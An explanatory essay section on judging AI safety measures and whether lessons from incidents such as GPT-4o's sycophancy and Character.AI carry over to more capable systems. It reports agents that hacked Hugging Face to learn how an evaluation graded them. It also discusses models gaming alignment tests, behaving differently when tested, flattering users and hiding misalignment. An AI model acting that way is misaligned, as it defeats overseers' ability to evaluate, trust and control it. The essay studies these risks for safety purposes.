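6. **Review date.** Name a day and a person who will decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the measure.

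The comparison group matters because harm can rise or fall for other reasons:

effect = change among affected people − change in the comparison group

To test Character.AI's limits, researchers could have surveyed the same teenagers before and after November 2025. Imagine that the share who had a harmful conversation with *any* chatbot in the past month fell from 6% to 4% among Character.AI's users, and from 5% to 4.5% among similar teenagers who used other services. The estimated effect would be a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, which is the 2-point fall among Character.AI's users minus the 0.5-point fall among the others. If researchers had counted only open-ended chats on registered minors' accounts, they would have found a fall to zero simply because the company had abolished those chats.

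When cases are rare, it is easy to misjudge whether a safety measure prevents recurrence. If similar cases used to come to light at random about twice a year, there is a 37% chance of seeing none for six months even if the measure does nothing. That chance falls to 5% only after 18 months without a case. Reporting delays make the necessary wait longer.

Checking for the same harm as well as the same cause would have helped with Grok. After the unauthorised prompt change in May 2025, xAI tightened its review of prompts. When Grok praised Hitler in July, the company could have correctly said that the old fault had not recurred, because these instructions were authorised, but that distinction mattered very little to the people reading Grok's answers.

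Safety measures can have serious side effects when people are attached to a product. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. It compares posts in related Reddit communities before and after each change, using other communities to account for general trends. Across these events, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these reactions were stronger when the change disrupted the relationship more or when the company gave users little help with the transition.

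These results measure what communities wrote, not the health of individuals, and they can't separate teenagers from other users. The sample also leans towards bad outcomes, because most changes were included only if a negative reaction had been documented. Still, the finding is a good reason for a company to prepare users for such a change. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially among the most attached. Character.AI gave its users 27 days' notice and lowered the time limit in steps, which was better than an overnight shutdown.

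Laws, like products, need scheduled reviews. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that chatbot laws target design features instead of content, and that legislators review each law's impact after enacting it.

### Measures that move harm or hide it

Harm moves when people or attackers go somewhere else. For example, a banned propagandist might switch to a downloaded model, or a teenager might open another app. Only someone who follows the people or the campaign across services will notice that the harm has moved.

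A safety measure can also shift responsibility for a mistake without preventing it. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that recommends drugs that are dangerous in combination. If a hospital makes a nurse check its answers, the nurse takes the blame for any mistake that gets through, even if the nurse lacked the time or information to catch it. Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer can see the problem and has the power to stop it.

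A safety measure hides harm when it removes the sign people were using to detect it. Keyword filters are a common example. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, explain that a filter for "self-harm" may treat a public health campaign the same as a person in crisis, and that such filters miss harmful material when the wording changes. If a company then counts harmful conversations with the same list of words, the count will fall as soon as users learn to avoid those words, even if the harm continues. The company should use one method to block content and another to measure the result.

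Training can have the same effect on a model. Popchanovska and colleagues cite research arguing that training on human ratings may hide bad behaviour without removing it. A model that has stopped giving obvious compliments may still agree with whatever its user believes, and a test that counts compliments would not detect this.

Schwartz and Waters compare the available evidence with medical evidence. Benchmarks resemble laboratory results, and incident reports resemble a doctor's notes on individual patients. The equivalent of epidemiology, which follows many people in different places over time, is usually missing. That kind of evidence is the most likely to reveal harm that has moved or become hidden.

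### Why a sound lesson may change nothing

An organisation can identify the right cause, write a good requirement and still carry on as before. Kroll and colleagues reviewed decades of research on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They conclude that the hazards were often well known beforehand but that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in the cold, for example.

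Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest example of a measure that changed a warning without removing the danger. Its risk department ran a stress test and correctly found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, which left it exposed to rising rates. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it.

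Kroll and colleagues group such failures under six headings: underestimating risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto operators and users. Several fit the GPT-4o release, where managers trusted favourable test scores over the testers' unease. But because the researchers started from disasters, managers can't use the headings to decide which warnings to heed, and they have to choose, since they would never release anything if they stopped work at every warning.

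Paperwork alone is a poor safety measure. Kroll and colleagues warn of *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation produces the documents of a safe company without reducing the risk. For example, Rao and colleagues found that 64,116 model descriptions on Hugging Face had a section on risks in July 2024, but 52,983 of those sections still contained the template's standard request to fill them in. Appointing an official critic doesn't help much either if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality.

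A more promising approach is to decide in advance which result will stop a launch. Engineers who keep large websites running use an *error budget* for this. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team postpones new features and works on reliability. Managers can usually override the rule, but this is deliberately difficult and they have to explain it afterwards. A chatbot company could set a similar budget for failed sycophancy tests, so that its staff debate how much flattery is acceptable before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

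Error budgets work for websites largely because an outage costs the company money. Flattery may bring users back, so a company that sets a strict limit on it could lose them to a competitor. Kroll and colleagues argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulation. The timing in the Character.AI case is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it. The company restricted sexual conversations with minors eight months after Setzer's death, on the day his mother sued.

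## What present cases show about more capable systems

Companies have already replaced many of the models behind the best-documented cases. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and later models differ from it in training and ability. Anyone who bases a safety measure on the GPT-4o case is assuming that its lessons still apply to those models. Researchers disagree about how reliable that assumption is. Some think observed harm is the best guide available. Others suspect that present systems are safe mainly because they can't yet do much damage, and still others expect the most serious social harm to build up without incidents that a database could record.

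### Observed harm as a guide

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for learning from observed harm. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, giving people and institutions time to adapt. In their view, a better model matters only once somebody builds a product on it and organisations change how they work, and the two expect this to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 kinds of system used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

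One example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the usual treatment for sepsis, so the test data partly revealed which patients had sepsis. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this fault by thinking about AI in general.

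Hoffmann, who derived six mechanisms of harm from the AI Incident Database (AIID), concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", because many of the systems involved did one narrow task. A law that applies only to models trained with a lot of computing power would not cover these systems. But simple systems have been in use for longer, so they have had more opportunities to cause harm. The AIID also can't show what happens with systems far more capable than those in its records.

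In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast abilities such as hacking could improve. But they think their *continuity hypothesis* held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, so society got a warning and reacted to it.

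The argument from slow adoption is weaker for social influence than for hospitals. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electricity, but a chatbot can influence someone on the first day. ChatGPT also gained users very quickly, though Narayanan and Kapoor rightly separate the number of users from how much they use a product. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Even light use may be enough to influence people, however, since a voter needs to ask for advice only once.

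### Safety that may reflect limited ability

The continuity hypothesis has a weak point. Known incidents are the ones that agents failed to hide. If later agents hide their actions better, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might be severely *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones, and that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

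Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, the outside evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

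A safeguard that works today may still work on the next model, whereas protection that comes from a model's inability shrinks with every release. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data and reached a similar verdict on a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It found that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

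Present chatbots have only modest social influence, apparently because people rarely discuss politics with them. Limited ability is a less convincing explanation, since the survey experiments showed that chatbots can already shift political opinions in an open conversation. A more capable model wouldn't by itself lead people to discuss politics with it more often, but an assistant that chose a person's news and answered their mail might have more influence.

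Someone who believes that AI is safe only because it lacks some ability can give that explanation after every uneventful year, whether or not it is true. The explanation becomes useful when they name the missing ability, test each new model for it and say in advance what they expect to happen once a model has it.

### Harm that never becomes an incident

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling or breaking down. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and voters. If AI does more of the work, they have less reason to serve people. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible to whoever makes it, and those who refuse may lose out to competitors.

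Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, describe a danger that doesn't require AI to replace human labour. They assume that the models do what their users want and that those wants are acceptable. The danger comes from the volume of use. For instance, agencies that consult the public on a new regulation have relied on the effort of writing a comment to keep the number of comments manageable.

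If ten officials can each read 50 comments a day, they can read 20,000 in a consultation of 40 working days. One person with a language model could submit 100,000, all of them polite, different and lawful. The agency would then have to restrict who may comment or stop reading every comment carefully. No single comment would count as an incident or warrant blocking by a filter on the model. After the 2020 US election, activists did something similar without AI by sending local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County had to divert staff from running elections. An agency could use AI to sort the comments, but the sorting would then determine whose comments officials read.

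Their predictions about public opinion are less settled. People's views may drift towards the same defaults if most of them consult a few similar chatbots, while chatbots that adapt to each user may harden whatever that user already believes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that it is hard to predict which effect will dominate, and think that the two could coexist. Their theory therefore offers little guidance until someone measures both effects. Researchers could survey the same people for several years and compare heavy users of chatbots with light ones, to see whether their opinions converge or move apart.

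Incident databases can't settle the question because, as Hoffmann notes, such harms rarely appear as separate events. Sharma and colleagues did find people handing personal decisions to a chatbot. This is the sort of small step the theory predicts, though it is still far from a society that can no longer govern itself.

### How much evidence a law needs

These disagreements affect what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), want policy to draw on scientific understanding and to speed up the production of evidence. They favour testing systems before release, monitoring them afterwards and more openness about companies' safety practices.

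In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. Harm that is easy to measure or has happened before will meet the standard sooner than harm that is diffuse or new. Companies also control much of the evidence, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries both used calls for more research to delay regulation. The paper therefore proposes 15 goals for rules that would uncover evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reporting.

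Both papers call for governments to make companies' behaviour more visible, but they differ on how far to restrict AI while the evidence is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence, because these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. Their objection is a good one against banning a technology, but much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which imposes little burden if the danger proves small.

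Waiting for conclusive evidence also assumes that somebody knows how to get it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned in training to game them. Cotra worries that talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature until companies make claims precise enough to check.

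AI developers have already taken precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* recounts how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build weapons such as biological ones. A company could apply the same rule to elections and withhold voting advice until it had shown that its chatbot doesn't favour a party. Users would lose a small convenience but could still use an ordinary voting guide.

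### What a clean record shows

Part of the dispute comes from conflating what present cases show about how often something happens with what they show about how it comes about. Findings about frequency are much harder to apply to a new system.

Suppose that a chatbot has had 10,000 conversations of a certain kind and none of them caused harm. The limit of 3 ÷ *n* used earlier for release tests, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, puts the true rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. It assumes that each conversation has the same probability of causing harm, independently of the others. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance of such a clean record is only about 5%:

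(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

The limit applies only to that system in that setting, and real data often violate its assumptions. If 200 people had 50 conversations each, and the harm depends mostly on the person, the sample size is closer to 200 than to 10,000, and the limit becomes 1.5% of people. If the search finds only half of the harmful conversations, the original limit doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%. Anthropic, for example, found that its first scan for break-ins had missed a batch of transcripts.

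A new model has no record, so the rule gives no limit for it. A developer can point to earlier models, as Anthropic does, but then the sample consists of models instead of conversations. If ten models in a row had no severe misalignment, that record alone couldn't exclude a 26% chance that the next model has it, because (1 − 0.26)^10 is also about 0.05. This is true however many millions of conversations the ten models have handled. Tests of the new model may lower the figure. But even the 26% figure assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, and a sudden change with scale would make that assumption false.

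### When a mechanism carries over

A mechanism found in one model is more likely to apply to later ones, because it depends on conditions that anyone can check. GPT-4o's flattery is an example. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, often nobody in a conversation can establish who is right, so training on users' approval tends to reward agreement. We should expect the same pressure toward agreement in any other model trained the same way.

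How much a more capable model would flatter people is uncertain. It might find answers that are both welcome and true, or it might flatter people so subtly that neither they nor the testers notice. Other parts of its training could also outweigh the pressure to flatter. The advice to test for sycophancy before each release still applies, but the rate measured in GPT-4o doesn't, and the old test questions may not either.

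Investigators can also get the mechanism wrong, as OpenAI may have done when it blamed the April update alone. Relying on a mechanism that has appeared in very different systems is safer. One example is the pressure to save money, which was behind both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal. More advanced software would not remove that pressure.

### How quickly findings age

Investigations take time, and models change while they are under way. METR tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months:

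growth over *t* months = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

At the present pace, AI systems' time horizons grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. Almost 21 months passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the end of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI. Time horizons would grow more than fiftyfold in that time. Even during an eight-week experiment, they would grow by about 40%.

The pace of growth in time horizons looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it after allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Early in the year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* found tenfold yearly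 growth, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow down in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

The trend's meaning outside the tests is much less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

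Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These data give no evidence that persuasiveness doubles every 3.6 months.

Some findings become outdated faster than others. A finding about what agents can do on a computer network may be out of date by the time it is published, while one about how managers treat an inconvenient warning could hold for decades. Investigators should record the model version and date with every finding about ability, and repeat the tests that are easy to run whenever a new version is released.

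### Deciding whether a lesson transfers

Before applying a lesson to a more capable system, a team can ask:

1. **What kept the harm small?** If a safeguard did, test it again on the new system. If the old model simply wasn't able to do worse, plan for the day when a model is.
2. **Do the conditions behind the mechanism still exist?** Look at how the company trains the new model, what it earns money from and who can stop a launch.
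3. **Does the problem change with ability?** Run the same test on several generations of models. A rate that climbs from one to the next is a warning, and a flat one is mild reassurance.
4. **Would anybody notice?** A lesson from agents that left obvious traces says little about agents that don't.
5. **Does it predict anything?** Write down what the next model should do if the lesson is right, then check. A few correct predictions are worth more than a good explanation of an old case.

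The answers differ a good deal between lessons:

| Lesson | What it depends on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' approval can produce flattery | How companies train chatbots and what people like to hear | The pressure does, the rate doesn't |
| Hidden persuasion barely moved opinions in eight weeks | A restrained instruction and few openings in conversation | Only to similar products and habits |
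| Managers launched a model despite testers' unease | Competition and trust in favourable numbers | Probably, whatever the model can do |
| Agents that broke out were easy to trace | The agents' clumsiness | Poorly |

### Where experiments and forecasts have to take over

Recorded cases can't answer some of these questions, but experiments could. A developer could train models of several sizes with the same reward for user approval and measure whether flattery grows with size. Researchers could give informed volunteers a chatbot trained to persuade, before anyone releases such a product. Anthropic already draws on training processes that it designed to be adversarial when it judges how likely hidden misalignment is. Such experiments are better at showing what a model can do than what it will do unobserved, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic acknowledges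 that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

No experiment can reproduce the automation of most jobs, or a laboratory whose AI runs its own research, so planning for them has to rely on forecasts, which can change very quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their forecasts largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, although METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

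A forecast that changes so much with one uncertain estimate is a poor basis for deciding what a safety measure should contain, but it is more useful for deciding how early to have the measure ready. Legislators and companies can also have a measure take effect when a model reaches a certain score on an ability test, instead of on a fixed date. Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research is meant to work roughly this way. But if it is only "plausible" that a model has crossed such a threshold, it is unclear whether the measure should already be in force, so the threshold has to be defined precisely enough for the company and an outside evaluator to agree on whether a model has crossed it.
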